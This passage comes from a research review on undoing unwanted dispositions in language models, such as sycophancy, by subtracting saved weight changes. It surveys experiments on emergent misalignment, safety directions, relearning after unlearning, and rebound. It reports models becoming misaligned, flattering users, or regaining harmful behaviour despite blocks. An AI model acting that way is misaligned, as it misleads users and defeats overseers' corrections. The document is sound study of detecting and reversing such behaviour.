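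They then tested the explanation on a pre-trained language model, OLMo 2 1B, using facts it had already learned. One set of new facts assigned random employers, cities and languages to invented people. Recall of the old facts collapsed, recovered and then gradually declined, as in the small transformer. Another set named the manufacturers of real products, and with these, recall of the old facts never recovered during training. The researchers suggest that the kind of product is a clue to the kind of manufacturer, so the common shift stays useful for the new facts and training does not reduce it.

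Removing the largest singular direction from the change in each weight matrix restored most of the old facts that the product training had hidden. Removing a random direction of the same size made no difference. The edit also lowered recall of the new facts. But once the model had partly learned them, the edited version recalled more old facts than an unedited version with equal accuracy on the new ones. The edit was therefore better than stopping the training earlier.

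Abro and Tahir's DG-Hard does nearly the opposite, keeping the largest singular directions and discarding the small ones. A direction's size evidently doesn't indicate whether it holds useful learning or an unwanted shift. Training on many facts of one kind may put a shift common to all of them into the largest direction, while other training puts the main skill there.

These experiments cover only facts hidden by other facts, and include only one pre-trained model. But subtracting τ_d also shifts hidden states, by −τ_dμ on average at each matrix, so it could hide knowledge the model learned later. If recall falls after the subtraction, a developer could add back a little of this common shift. If many facts then return at once, the subtraction had hidden them rather than erased them.

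### Safety and usefulness in the same weight directions

The strongest evidence against behaviour and knowledge being stored separately comes from attempts to find the part of a model's weights that makes it safe. Several proposed defences assume that safety training changes the weights in special directions, and that blocking later changes in those directions will preserve the model's refusals. *Safety Subspaces Are Not Linearly Distinct* (Ponkshe, Shah and colleagues, 2025) tested this assumption on five Llama and Qwen models with about one to seven billion parameters.

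They took the weight difference between each base model and its aligned version and found its largest singular directions. For a matrix U whose columns are the top k directions, the part of a later weight change Δ that lies outside them is

(I − UUᵀ)Δ

To produce a weight change with both good and bad effects, they fine-tuned the aligned models on a mixture of 80% mathematics problems and 20% harmful questions and answers. In Qwen2.5-3B, this raised accuracy on school mathematics from 61% to 73% and the average harmfulness of answers to dangerous requests from 1.47 to 1.99, on a scale from 1 to 5. If the harmful part of the change lay in the supposed safety directions, removing those directions should have lowered harmfulness without changing mathematics accuracy.

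Usefulness and harmfulness fell together as the researchers removed more directions. Removing the supposed safety directions reduced harmfulness at a similar rate to removing random ones but hurt mathematics more, so a developer would have done better to pick directions at random. In experiments on both purely useful and purely harmful training, keeping only the part of a weight change inside the supposed safety directions preserved more of its effect than keeping a random part of equal size. Ponkshe and colleagues conclude that any weight change in these directions has a large effect on behaviour.

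They also measured how much the main directions of different weight changes overlap, on a scale from 0 (perpendicular) to 1 (identical). In the aligned models, the useful and harmful changes overlapped more with each other than the harmful change did with the alignment change. No single layer separated the useful changes from the harmful ones, and the results were similar when they made the models safe with a different training method.

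This is strong evidence against finding a disposition by taking the largest directions of a weight change, but weaker evidence that no selective edit exists. Zhou, Qiu and colleagues, who chose their directions from the network's outputs on harmful requests, restored refusals with little damage to other abilities. Two weight changes can also overlap and still satisfy weight disentanglement. In addition, harmfulness rose by only about half a point on a five-point scale, so a modest selective effect would be hard to detect.

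Ponkshe and colleagues began with a single weight change that mixed two kinds of learning and tried to separate them afterwards. Their position was closer to OpenAI's in April 2025 than to that of a developer who saved θ1. They did not test subtracting a saved τ_d.

### A persona that precedes the fine-tuning

Experiments on emergent misalignment have located a disposition more precisely, in the hidden states. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (Nadaf, 2026) began with Qwen2.5-14B before any harmful fine-tuning. The model processed the same response twice, once after a prompt that described the speaker as dangerously reckless and once after one that described the speaker as careful. Since the response was identical, the difference between the hidden states reflected how the prompt described the speaker.

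Nadaf did this for code, medicine, finance and sports, and kept the four main directions of difference for each subject. The overlap between subjects was 0.51, compared with 0.0008 expected for random sets of four directions in the model's 5,120-dimensional hidden states. The model therefore already represented recklessness similarly across unrelated subjects.

To block these directions, Nadaf replaced each hidden state h at three of the layers with

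h − VVᵀh

where the columns of V are perpendicular unit vectors that span the directions. Applying this throughout fine-tuning on bad advice reduced the rate of misaligned answers from 27.7% to zero. Blocking the same number of random directions left the rate at 27.5%. Adding a push along the persona directions to the original model had the opposite effect and produced misaligned answers up to 45.4% of the time, without any fine-tuning.

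Blocking the directions after fine-tuning, while the model wrote its answers, was much less effective. It removed 36% of the misalignment, with a confidence interval from 17% to 52%. By then, the model may have had other ways of producing the behaviour, or blocking at this stage may miss part of a single mechanism. The experiment can't distinguish between these explanations. The 36% figure is more relevant than the complete prevention for a developer who notices a disposition only after training.

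After training, Nadaf subtracted the persona component from the weight change but found no reliable reduction in misalignment. The component made up only 0.3% of the change by squared size. Preventing the weights from changing along the persona directions during training did not help either, as 26.6% of answers were still misaligned, compared with 26.7% without the restriction. Training evidently encodes the disposition in the weights along different directions from those in which the model represents the persona.

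This result is evidence against saving and subtracting only a small, interpretable piece of τ_d, not against subtracting all of it. All three edits also used the same simple method to translate persona directions into weight directions, and a better method might work.

The intervention that completely prevented misalignment also stopped the model from learning the narrow behaviour in its training data, which was giving bad advice. Its score for that behaviour fell from 0.90 to zero. Part of the fall is automatic, because the score comes from the same alignment rating as the measure of misalignment. Nadaf did not test the model's general abilities, so the intervention might have removed its ability to portray a bad character as well as its tendency to act like one. None of the training taught the model new facts that the intervention would have needed to preserve.

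### Attention heads that misaligned models share

A transformer's attention layers consist of many small units called heads, which carry information from one token to another. If only a few heads produce a disposition, a developer might reset those and leave the rest of the network unchanged. In *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026), Haseeb and Tahir looked for such heads in three versions of Qwen2.5-3B. They had fine-tuned one on bad medical advice, one on risky financial advice and one on dangerous advice about extreme sports.

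Researchers calculated the average difference between the hidden states for misaligned and aligned answers. They then took the output of one attention head at a time from a fine-tuned model, put it into the original model, and measured how far this moved the hidden state in the misaligned direction. Three of the five heads with the largest effects were the same in all three models.

Next, they had each fine-tuned model generate answers with the outputs of its top five heads replaced by the original model's outputs for those heads. For comparison, they did the same with ten random sets of heads from the same layers.

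| Misaligned answers | Medical model | Financial model | Sports model |
|---|---|---|---|
| No replacement | 38.9% | 50.7% | 41.7% |
| Five selected heads | 22.9% | 12.5% | 11.1% |
| Five random heads, average | 33.5% | 55.3% | 42.6% |

Changing fewer than 1% of the network's 576 heads removed between 41% and 75% of the misalignment, and the answers remained at least as coherent as before. This looks better than the third that Nadaf removed after training, but the models, prompts and scoring differ. The intervention also does more than delete a direction, because the original model's heads respond to the original model's earlier layers and so bring in some of their processing too.

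The evidence that other abilities survive is weak. The main test used only nine prompts, with 16 answers to each. The number of correct answers to 30 elementary mathematics questions changed by at most one, but a test this small would reveal only severe damage. Haseeb and Tahir note that this doesn't establish that general capability is intact.

Using this method for partial reversion would require running θ0 alongside θ2 and replacing the outputs of five of θ2's heads with those from θ0. The rest of θ2 would keep its later learning. But θ0 was not trained on the new facts, so θ2 could lose any that it retrieves through those heads. Testing the edited model on facts θ2 learned after the misalignment would show whether this happens.

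### Doubts about emergent misalignment

Much of the evidence about where dispositions sit comes from emergent misalignment, so it matters how reliable that phenomenon is. Rao and colleagues reproduced the misalignment when they trained Qwen2.5-14B alternately on bad and good financial advice. After a round of good advice, the model stayed aligned even when they trained it on bad advice again. This apparent immunity, like the rapid recovery, disappeared once they matched the lengths of the good and bad answers.

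Rao and colleagues also checked an earlier report that the weights of a very small adapter suddenly change direction as the model becomes misaligned. They saw one such turn about 200 steps into training, but it did not match a change in behaviour and did not recur in later rounds. Developers therefore can't rely on such a turn to identify the checkpoint where a disposition begins. Rao and colleagues conclude that existing demonstrations of emergent misalignment may overstate its robustness, but they don't claim that it is unreal.

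Nadaf replies that the length difference was in the good answers Rao and colleagues generated for retraining, not in the original studies' data. The observations about adapter weights are also only correlations. In contrast, blocking or adding the persona directions changes behaviour, while doing the same with random directions does not.

But Nadaf's own results are another reason for caution. Betley and colleagues originally found that insecure code caused broad misalignment, while similar code presented as teaching material mostly did not. In Nadaf's version, the insecure code produced misaligned answers 1.8% to 5.2% of the time and the teaching material 4.5% to 8.0%, so the expected difference was absent or reversed. Nadaf also cites a 2026 study by Schreiber and Goldstein that largely failed to reproduce emergent misalignment across open models.

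The persona study and the attention-head study both used Qwen2.5 models with LoRA adapters. Their interventions show how some misaligned models of this family work, but flattery that a much larger model learns from user feedback might have a different internal basis.

### Compact in the hidden states, spread out in the weights

Ponkshe and colleagues also looked for separate safety directions in hidden states. They recorded the model's activity on sets of 5,000 harmless or harmful prompts and compared the main directions in which it varied. The directions for two harmful sets sometimes overlapped less with each other than with those for the harmless set. This seems to conflict with Nadaf's result, probably because the main directions of activity over thousands of different prompts reflect general features of the text, such as subject and format. Nadaf kept the text identical and changed only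 the description of the speaker, which cancels most of those features. A few directions out of 5,120 can control a disposition without being among the main directions of ordinary activity.

A network's many layers can explain the contrast between hidden states and weights. Suppose a later layer makes the model flatter users when the hidden state has a large component along a direction v. Training can increase that component through many small weight changes in earlier layers, each responding to some common feature of the input. The disposition is then a single direction in the hidden states but is spread across many changes in the weights. Some of those changes may use features that the model also uses for chemistry or mathematics, so removing them one by one would damage its knowledge of those subjects. Subtracting their combined shift along v from the hidden state might avoid that damage.

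This would fit the results of both Gröger and colleagues and Nadaf, and it suggests that fine-tuning often makes more use of abilities the model already has. Gröger and colleagues found that trait vectors trained on 32 examples had 83% of the effect of those trained on 80, even on new questions. For the word table, vectors trained on eight letters gave correct answers to 28% of questions about those letters but to almost none about the other 18. A trait can spread from a few examples because the model can already express it, while each arbitrary fact has to be learned separately.

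For a partial reversion, the developer only has to stop the model from flattering by default and can leave its ability to flatter, which θ0 also had. That may take a smaller change than erasing a fact would. Reversion is harder when later learning has come to depend on the default, as it did in the two-weight model when the later input was (1, 1).

None of these studies gave a network a disposition, taught it unrelated facts afterwards, and then measured both in the same network. Gröger and colleagues trained traits and maps in separate adapters, Palit and colleagues studied only facts, and the misalignment experiments added no later knowledge. A direct test could calculate the disposition's shift τ_dμ from the saved checkpoints and subtract it while θ2 runs, leaving the weights unchanged. Gröger and colleagues' adapters had most of their effect while the model read the question. They kept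 83% of their gain when active only at that stage, compared with 12% when active only while the model wrote its answer. The test should therefore subtract the shift at both the question and answer tokens, and compare the result with subtracting the whole of τ_d from the weights.

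## Whether a removed disposition comes back

A test run just after a reversion shows only whether the model flatters users now. The flattery may return if developers keep training the model, and the risk depends on what the reversion did. It may only have suppressed the disposition, much as new facts can hide old ones, in which case a little training would bring it back. Even if the reversion erased the disposition, leaving the model no closer to flattery than one that never had it, the model may rebuild it from other things it knows.

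### Relearning tests

Researchers test whether a behaviour was erased or only suppressed by trying to bring it back. In a relearning test, they fine-tune the edited model and measure how quickly the removed ability returns. Most of these tests come from machine unlearning and concern facts, not dispositions.

*Unlearning Isn't Deletion* (2025) reports that unlearning cut the Yi-6B model's score on the forgotten material from 78.9 to 0, and that fine-tuning then restored it to 78.2. Neither special prompts nor compressing the weights to four bits had brought the material back, so the knowledge would have seemed gone in a test that involved no training.

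Further training can restore a forgotten item even if the training data doesn't contain it. In *Unlearning or Obfuscating?* (2024), researchers took a model that had unlearned the Harry Potter books and trained it on the names of characters close to Hermione Granger, but not on hers. They could then recover her name. *Not All Change Is Damage* (Li, Tao and colleagues, 2026) cites a study in which a model had stopped producing the names of invented authors. Training it on questions phrased in the same way, but about other authors, restored those names.

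Evidence is mixed on whether training on unrelated data brings back a removed disposition. This case matters most for a reversion because the model will mostly go on to learn other things. *Beyond Forgetting* (2026) found that a few samples related to the forgotten material fully restored it, but unrelated samples did not.

### A concept revived by unrelated training

Kodama, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Empirical Unlearning with Combinatorial Interpretability*, did revive erased concepts with unrelated data, in networks small enough to inspect weight by weight. Each network had two layers and learned a logical formula such as

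(x1 and x2 and x3 and x4) or (x5 and x6 and x7 and x8) or ...

The network should answer yes if all the variables in at least one group are true. Each group stands for a concept, and the first-layer weights show which neurons detect it. The researchers tried three ways of erasing one group while preserving the network's ability to recognise the others. They then trained the network only on examples of the other groups for up to 60 passes through the data. They counted the erased group as recovered once the network recognised 80% of that group's examples.

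| How they erased the group | Networks that recovered it | Median passes needed | Cosine distance from the original weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training the network to fail on it | 46% | 37 | 0.002 or less |
| Subtracting a task vector | 83% | 14 | 0.004 to 0.017 |
| Distilling the other groups into a student | 0% | – | About 1 |

A distance of 0 means the weights point in the same direction as before, and 1 means they are perpendicular. Subtraction had barely moved the weights, so the structure that detected the group was still there. The distilled networks had a different structure, and could relearn the group from examples of it alone but not from a mixture of all the groups. Lee and colleagues' student networks, which were slow to relearn Korean, fit this pattern.

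Kodama and colleagues also asked whether later training had disturbed the edit at random or reversed it. They compared the weight change made by later training with the change that would return the erased network to its original weights. The share of the first change that lay parallel to the second averaged at least 0.96. They conclude that concepts share features, so training on one group restores features that another needs. However, the parallel share was about as high for groups that nobody had erased, so it may partly reflect a tendency for a group's weights to move together.

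This experiment subtracted a vector obtained from extra training on the concept, as Abdelraheem and colleagues did against backdoors. Subtracting a saved τ_d instead cancels the change that produced the disposition and might leave less of it behind, but the experiment did not test that.

### Behaviour that returns by another route

A disposition can also come back while the original edit or block stays in place. Ustaomeroglu and Qu (2026), in *BLOCK-EM*, observed this when they tried to prevent emergent misalignment in Llama 3.1 8B. They used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that rewrites a hidden state as a combination of many separate features. From more than 60,000 features at the 20th of the model's 32 layers, they chose 20 that could both cause and cure misalignment when turned up or down. They then fine-tuned the model on bad financial advice with an added penalty. For features that rise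 with misalignment, the penalty was

λΣ max(0, z_k − z_k⁰)²

where z_k is the strength of feature k in the model being trained and z_k⁰ is its strength in the original. Features that fall with misalignment had the mirror image of this term.

After one pass through the data, with the later layers frozen, the penalty cut misalignment from 38% to 3%, and the model still learned to give bad financial advice. With more passes, misalignment gradually returned, even under a strong penalty. Freezing the later layers did not prevent this, so the cause lay at or before layer 20. Replacing the hidden state at that layer with the original model's at each generated token removed the misalignment again. A new search found other features at the same layer that could control misalignment, and blocking these along with the original set kept the rate lower. Training had apparently produced the same behaviour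 through features the penalty did not cover.

Nadaf completely prevented misalignment, also by blocking a few directions, but this experiment suggests that the effect might weaken over longer training. The experiment doesn't show that a blocked disposition returns when the data doesn't reward it, because here the data kept rewarding bad advice.

The encouragement can be slight. Glass, Tucker and colleagues (2026), in *Does Fine-Tuning Undo Activation Steering?*, edited the weights of five chatbots to suppress an established behaviour, then fine-tuned all the weights on a general collection of questions and answers. Only about 0.1% of the examples showed the suppressed behaviour. Even so, the edit lost 69% of its effect on average. If E is the edit and U the weight change from the later training, the share of the edit that training reversed is

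−(U·E)/(E·E)

This share never exceeded 0.79%. The behaviour had returned while the edit was still almost intact, and Glass and colleagues did not trace how this happened. Reinforcement learning on other data, which opposed the edit less directly, removed only 2% of its effect. An edit that shortened answers also lasted better on average, probably because little in the data favoured long answers, though two of the five models lost most of it under supervised fine-tuning.

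A developer therefore can't confirm a reversion by checking that −τ_d is still present in the weights.

### The rebound effect

The behaviour that returned in that study was one the chatbots had before the edit. *Language Models Resist Alignment* (2024) introduced the term "rebound" for the tendency of fine-tuned models to return quickly towards their pre-trained state when later training pushes them that way. The paper attributes this to the enormous volume of pre-training data, which keeps the model close to that state, and says that more thoroughly aligned models return faster. *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection* (2026) notes that larger models rebounded more strongly in the original experiments, declining more steeply at first and more slowly afterwards.

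Huang, Chen and Dong (2026), in *Alignment Dynamics in LLM Fine-Tuning*, derived a formula for rebound. Its simplest version concerns one prompt with a fixed set of possible answers, and assumes that training on one answer does not directly favour another. Let s be the probability that the model flatters. Let a_i be the share of each answer among the flattering ones, b_i the share of each among the candid ones, and p_i its frequency in the new training data. One small training step then changes s in proportion to

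s(1 − s)[Σ(a_i − b_i)p_i − sΣa_i² + (1 − s)Σb_i²]

The first sum is the pull of the new data, and the other two terms are the rebound. The rebound pushes flattery down when the model nearly always flatters and up when it hardly ever does. If the new data match the model's own answers exactly, the terms cancel and nothing changes. θ0 does not appear in the formula, so the formula describes a pull away from extremes rather than towards a particular checkpoint.

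The sums of squares measure how narrow the model's answers are. Suppose the model flatters 90% of the time and otherwise gives one of ten equally common candid answers. If it always gives the same compliment, the rebound is −0.9 + 0.01 = −0.89. If it has ten equally common compliments, the rebound is −0.09 + 0.01 = −0.08, about one-eleventh as large. A disposition learned from varied examples should therefore last longer.

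Huang and colleagues could not measure these forces in a large language model, so they tested the formula's predictions. They trained base models to answer safely and then unsafely, or to give misaligned answers and then good ones. In both cases, the models quickly returned to their starting level during the second stage, however long the first had lasted. To test the effect of narrow training data, they taught safety with four datasets, ranging from a single fixed template to answers in many styles. Among models that were equally safe at first, those trained on narrower data lost their safety faster, even when the later training was on general instructions unrelated to safety.

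A different calculation gives another reason why concentrated training is fragile. *A loss curvature account of fine-tuning fragility* expands the effect of a later weight change δ on the error for the fine-tuned behaviour:

g·δ + ½δᵀHδ

Here g is the gradient of that error and H is the matrix of its second derivatives. If δ is perpendicular to g, the first term is zero, but the second can still raise the error. In Pythia-70M, a small model, the second term mattered more when fine-tuning data made up a larger share of the training mixture. The effect of short, concentrated training in candour might therefore fade during later, unrelated training.

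*A Gravitational Interpretation of Fine-Tuning Reversion* (2026) describes rebound as movement in the hidden states. The researchers defined a direction pointing back towards the state produced by the large early phases of training. During fine-tuning after safety training, the shift in hidden states had a cosine of 0.43 with this direction after one update and 0.65 by the twentieth. Blocking movement along it lowered the rate of harmful answers from 19.0% to 8.5%, with little loss of performance on the new task. The researchers don't claim that it is the only direction involved, and the remaining 8.5% is consistent with there being others. After a reversion, a developer could try blocking the direction from the reverted model back to the flattering one, though the block might weaken with long training, as it did in Ustaomeroglu and Qu's experiment.

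### When rebound helps a reversion

A model rebounds towards whichever behaviour it was trained on more. If a brief fine-tuning taught a candid model to flatter, ordinary later learning may already have removed some of the flattery, and a small correction may be enough. Askin and colleagues' misaligned chatbots fit this pattern, as they were easy to realign.

If the flattery predates the change being undone, as most of the sycophancy in Yang and colleagues' models does, rebound makes the flattery more likely to return, because candour taught to such a model is a shallow change that later training may remove. Rebound can also take the model past θ0 to an earlier state. If θ0 owed its refusals to safety training, further training that weakens the unwanted disposition may also weaken the refusals, which the developer never intended.

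A model that has returned to its old behaviour still differs from the original model. Huang and colleagues trained models towards a behaviour, reversed it by further training, and then trained them towards it again. They started the last stage from checkpoints whose scores had returned to about the original level. The longer the first stage had lasted, the faster the behaviour came back. This held for safety, emergent misalignment and positive or negative film reviews. A few training steps brought back full misalignment.

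They attribute this to the first stage changing which answers the model would give if it did misbehave, even when it rarely does. In the formula, this brings a_i closer to p_i and strengthens the pull of the same data when they reappear. A reverted chatbot might likewise learn flattery from users more quickly than one that had never flattered. But the researchers reversed the behaviour by retraining, so the result may not apply to subtracting a saved τ_d. Rao and colleagues' doubts about emergent misalignment are another reason for some caution.

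### Facts that change a persona

Even if a reversion erased the disposition, the knowledge left in the model might bring it back, because a model can infer from facts what sort of character it should be. Betley and colleagues showed in 2025 that fine-tuning a model on archaic bird names could make it answer unrelated questions as if it were the nineteenth century.

*In-context learning alone can induce weird generalisation* describes how fine-tuning a model on innocuous facts about a historical figure can lead it to adopt that figure's persona, although no single fact identifies the person. Berczi, Kim and colleagues produced the same effect without training by putting such facts about Adolf Hitler in the prompt of Llama 3.3 70B. After five to ten facts, the model began to identify as Hitler, and its alignment score on unrelated questions fell from about 92 to about 53. The change was abrupt,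 with the halfway point at about six facts. *Consistency Training Along the Transformer Stack* (2026) uses the same kind of test with 44 personas, each described by 16 facts, and attributes the adopted persona to the pattern across the facts.

Since Berczi and colleagues left the weights unchanged, the model must already have been able to play the character. Similarly, a model edited to stop flattering by default can probably still flatter. Learning new chemistry gives it little reason to do so. Learning from records of its own conversations is riskier, because a model that learns it praised every user last year could conclude that it is the kind of assistant that praises users. If the effect has a threshold, the model might still pass every test after learning the first few such records, then start flattering again after a few more.

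None of these experiments removed a disposition first, so this remains a hypothesis. If the same facts would also make the reference model flatter users, the return of flattery doesn't mean the reversion failed. The developer would have to change the facts, or how the model learns them, to prevent the flattery.

Training history can also affect how widely a newly learned behaviour spreads. *The Persona Hierarchy Model* (2026) reports that when a model was first fine-tuned without a system prompt, behaviour it later learned under a particular system prompt appeared more widely in other contexts, even when the two stages taught different behaviours. If such a model later learned to flatter in one role, such as selling cars, the flattery might therefore spread further than it would without the earlier fine-tuning.

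### Traits held in optimizer state

A trait can also survive outside the weights. The optimizer is the part of the training program that turns gradients into weight changes, and common ones such as Adam keep a running average of past gradients:

m_t = βm_{t−1} + (1 − β)g_t

This average, called the first moment, keeps moving the weights in the direction of old gradients after the data that produced them is gone.

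Xu (2026), in *Stored in Optimizer State, Valued by Later Training*, tested whether optimizer state can carry a trait. In a subliminal learning experiment, some small Qwen models trained on number sequences from a teacher that preferred owls, and others trained on sequences from a teacher without that preference. Xu then copied parts of the training state from the first group of students into the second. Copying only the optimizer's first moment initially left the recipient's weights and answers unchanged, but during later training on data unrelated to owls, its weights and hidden states drifted away from those of an untouched copy. Copying the weights and the first moment together reproduced the full effect on the final behaviour.

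The later data also determined what the stored difference did. Xu applied three specially designed courses of training to the same difference and measured how much it changed the model's relative preference for owls. The average effects were −0.658, +0.008 and +0.658 on a log-likelihood scale, so a trait that is invisible when training pauses can become an aversion, nothing or a preference. With ordinary training data in various random orders, the effect was positive in 29 cases and negative in 13, and a calculation from the stored state and the planned training predicted every sign.

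This matters mainly to a developer who edits the weights in the middle of a training run and then continues with the old optimizer state. With the usual β of 0.9, a gradient's contribution to the average falls below 1% of its initial size after 44 steps, but by then it has already changed the weights. Resetting the first moment after the edit removes this route, and a new run normally starts with it at zero. The experiments used small models and weak traits, and on Llama they followed the behaviour for only eight to sixteen updates.

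### What a test of permanence would include

Any capable model can learn to flatter, so a convincing test must compare the reverted model with a reference model that never had the disposition. Both are trained on the same flattering examples, and t_rev and t_ref are the numbers of steps that the reverted and reference models need to reach a chosen level of flattery. If the disposition was erased, t_rev should be about equal to t_ref. A much smaller t_rev suggests that it was only suppressed. By this standard, the skill that Wang and colleagues subtracted from their robot controller was partly suppressed, not erased. If no reference model exists, θ0 is a rough substitute.

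Slow relearning alone doesn't show that a disposition was removed, because a damaged model learns everything slowly. *LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE* (2026) tested relearning in 11 unlearned versions of Llama 3.1 8B. Two versions with little general damage regained 27 and 30 percentage points of accuracy on the forgotten material. Some others regained little, but only because their general behaviour had collapsed. The developer should therefore also compare how quickly the two models learn a neutral new task.

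Li and colleagues show that a model can be made to resist relearning what it has forgotten without also resisting new tasks. They rehearse relearning on a copy of the edited model, record the weight change, and train the edited model to keep the target forgotten after that change is applied. To protect other abilities, they compare its answers with those of a reference model that has received the same change. On average, this lowered relearning by 30.4 points when the later training was on the forgotten material and by 9.9 points when it was harmless, while accuracy on new tasks rose by 3.5 points. When the reference model did not receive the change, relearning stayed about as low, but the edited model learned new tasks less well than it did without the defence.

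The developer should also try several kinds of later training: flattering answers, related material such as persuasive writing, and neutral text like what the model will be trained on next. With the neutral text, the developer would check whether flattery rises in the reverted model but not in the reference. Both models should also answer questions after the prompt gives them harmless facts about a flattering character, since a few facts can bring out a persona when ordinary questions don't. If training continues from the same run, the developer should test it both with the old optimizer state and with a fresh one.

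At each stage, the developer has to measure both the flattery and the knowledge learned later, over several random seeds. Ustaomeroglu and Qu's block failed only with longer training, so a test should last at least as long as the training the developer expects the model to receive.

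## What the results mean for digital minds that store memories in weights

The experiments so far have mostly tested whether an edited network can still answer questions or perform tasks. A digital mind that wanted to undo a change to its character would also want to remember what had happened to it since the change. How hard that is depends first on where it stores its memories.

*AI Meets Brain* (2025) distinguishes memory in a language model's weights, in its context window (the text it is currently processing) and in an external store that a program searches when needed. Restoring θ0 erases only the memories in the weights. The restored model can still use the external store and the text in the context window, though it has to process that text again because the intermediate results θ2 saved while reading it were computed with θ2's weights.

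Memory in weights is also the hardest to manage. *Learning to Remember*, a survey of memory systems by Han, Yu and colleagues (2026), rates it weakest for auditing and deletion, and external stores strongest. *Memory in the Age of AI Agents* (2025) describes a compromise that keeps memories in adapters attached to a frozen base model.

### Restoring the weights and handing over the notes

Many language-model agents, which carry out tasks over long periods, keep their memories in notes. The operator of such an agent can already restore its old weights and give it all the notes it has written since. The agent then loses the skills it learned in its newer weights and anything it never wrote down.

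How much the notes preserve depends on which model writes them and in what format. Goyal and Ray (2026), in *Does Your Agent's Memory Survive a Model Upgrade?*, had two small models, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B, take notes on 48 invented histories, then tested each model on its own notes and on the other's. When the notes were free-form summaries, both models did better with Qwen's. Qwen answered 47% of the questions from its own notes and 34% from Llama's, while Llama answered 48% from Qwen's notes and 38% from its own. When the notes were records with a fixed format, it made almost no difference which model had written them.

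About 80% of the missing accuracy came from information lost when the summaries were written. Rewriting the summaries without the original history never brought a model back to 90% of its performance with its own notes. With the original history, Qwen reached that level in 34 of 48 cases, but Llama never did because it hit its output limit every time. θ0 and θ2 have far more in common than Llama and Qwen do, so θ0 might read θ2's notes more easily, but it could not recover what θ2 left out.

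Even a full record may not replace memory in weights. Suri and Manocha (2026), in *Instant Weight-Space Consolidation for Long-Term Memory in LLMs*, gave models a searchable record of past conversations and an adapter that a second network had produced from the same conversations. On one test, the adapter raised accuracy by 7 to 11 percentage points over the record alone. It still added 4 to 5 points when the researchers gave the model the exact passages containing the answer. On a second test, two of the three models gained so little that the improvement could have been due to chance.

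Suri and Manocha's method could help with a reversion, because the second network produces the adapter in a single pass, without training the model on the conversations. A developer who had built such a network for θ0 could turn a year of saved conversations into an adapter for the restored model, though Suri and Manocha did not test this.

The restored model would read the notes with its old dispositions, as intended, but the notes can also influence its behaviour. In *Towards Identity-Preserving LLM Agents under Model Transition*, Kang, Hsu and colleagues (2026) gave three models the same notes, which described an assistant that always follows the rules and recorded three occasions when it had resisted pressure to cut corners. The researchers then pressed each model to break rules in simulated workplace decisions. The notes raised the rate at which one model followed the rules by 5.8 percentage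 points and made no clear difference to the other two. With identical notes, the models followed the rules between 93.8% and 97.1% of the time, and the differences between two of the three pairs of models were larger than chance would explain.

A flattering agent's notes might therefore make a restored model more flattering, or they might have no effect. Kang and colleagues wrote the notes themselves and compared unrelated models, so the size of the effect on a restored checkpoint is unknown. They also told the models that their infrastructure had changed but their identity had not, and this did not clearly change any model's compliance. Every model in every run expressed a strong commitment to the rules before the test, so those statements did not help predict compliance. Asking a reverted mind whether it is its old self again would probably be just as uninformative, so a test should examine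 its behavior.

### Facts, skills, events and what they meant

Memories also differ in kind. Some are facts, such as a friend's birthday, and some are skills, such as keeping a conversation going. Others are records of events, which link what happened, when, where and with whom. Evaluative memories record what an event meant to the one who lived it, for instance that an evening was a triumph or an ordeal.

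Experiments on undoing changes have covered facts, such as the contents of company documents, and skills, such as mathematics, programming and opening a simulated drawer, but hardly any records of events. *REMem* (2026) describes memory in weights as poorly grounded in specific experiences. *Engram Injection* (2026) tests whether weights can hold such records, using 100 invented facts about identity, preferences, relationships and events, spread over 180 days. Its questions cover when something happened, what came first and which information is out of date. But a model could learn those dates the way it learns the dates of battles, so correct answers would not show that it remembers experiencing the events. The experiment also did not undo an earlier change.

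The closest test of evaluative memory used notes. In *Memory Canonicalization*, Vadnere and Lonarkar (2026) rewrote notes to put the emotion, its strength and its subject in separate fields, so that models would not have to infer them from the tone. In their example, a note mentions both the death of a user's dog and a rescheduled appointment. The program splits it into two notes and marks the first as strongly negative and the second as neutral. In a test with three models, rewriting raised a score for consistent emotional interpretation from 0.68 to 0.73 out of 1, but the gain was not significant after correction for six comparisons. The method is also meant to record users' feelings, not a model's view of its own past.

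Reverting a digital mind's dispositions could affect the two parts of an evaluative memory differently. If the mind remembers enjoying a party, one part is the knowledge that the party was enjoyable, which is a fact like any other. The other is its present reaction to remembering the party, such as wanting to go again. The mind produces that reaction each time from the stored record and its current dispositions, so the reaction can change even if the record is intact.

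### A mind that removes its shyness

Suppose a digital mind edits its weights to remove its shyness, spends a year making friends, and then decides to have the shyness back. The mind's memories of the year depend on the missing shyness to different degrees:

| Memory | What need not depend on the removed trait | What may depend on it |
|---|---|---|
| A friend's birthday | All of it | Nothing |
| How to talk to strangers | Knowing what to say | Saying it without hesitation |
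| Singing at a party | The date, the place and the guests | Understanding why it volunteered |
| Enjoying that party | Knowing that it did | Wanting to do it again |
| "I like meeting people" | Knowing that this was true last year | Its truth now |

Friendship combines several of these. *Sharing the World with Digital Minds* (Shulman and Bostrom, 2020) suggests that its basic constituents might be loyalty, mutual understanding and a history of past interaction. The history could survive as records of events, and the mind's understanding of its friends as facts. The friends' understanding of the mind would be partly out of date, and no edit to the mind's weights can change that. Loyalty is a disposition, but the mind acquired it during the year, so it belongs to τ_k, the learning to be kept. If the test for shyness counted warmth towards friends as a sign that the shyness was still missing,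 the developer might subtract too much and remove the loyalty as well.

The model with two weights shows why the enjoyment is harder to keep than the birthday. Its output is how much the mind enjoys an occasion. The first weight is for the presence of strangers and the second is for that of a friend, Ana. The shy mind has θ0 = (−1, 0), so it scores an evening among strangers, with input (1, 0), at −1. Removing the shyness gives θ1 = (1, 0), so the change τ_d is (2, 0).

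The mind then goes to a party with Ana and many strangers, input (1, 1), and loves it, so training raises the output for that input to 3. The output at θ1 was already 1, so training adds the remaining 2 by raising each weight by 1, which gives θ2 = (2, 1). Subtracting τ_d leaves (0, 1). The mind is now indifferent to strangers instead of shy, and the party it loved scores only 1, down from 3.

The reference model keeps the enjoyment but not the shyness. Training θ0 directly to score the party at 3 gives (1, 2), which also teaches this mind to like strangers exactly as much as θ1 did. Ana's birthday, by contrast, could be stored in a third weight that neither input uses, so subtraction would not change it.

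A real network has many more features, so it could link the pleasure to the music or to that particular evening without changing its attitude to strangers. Nobody knows how often this would happen, because no experiment has given a network evaluative memories and then reverted the trait that shaped them.

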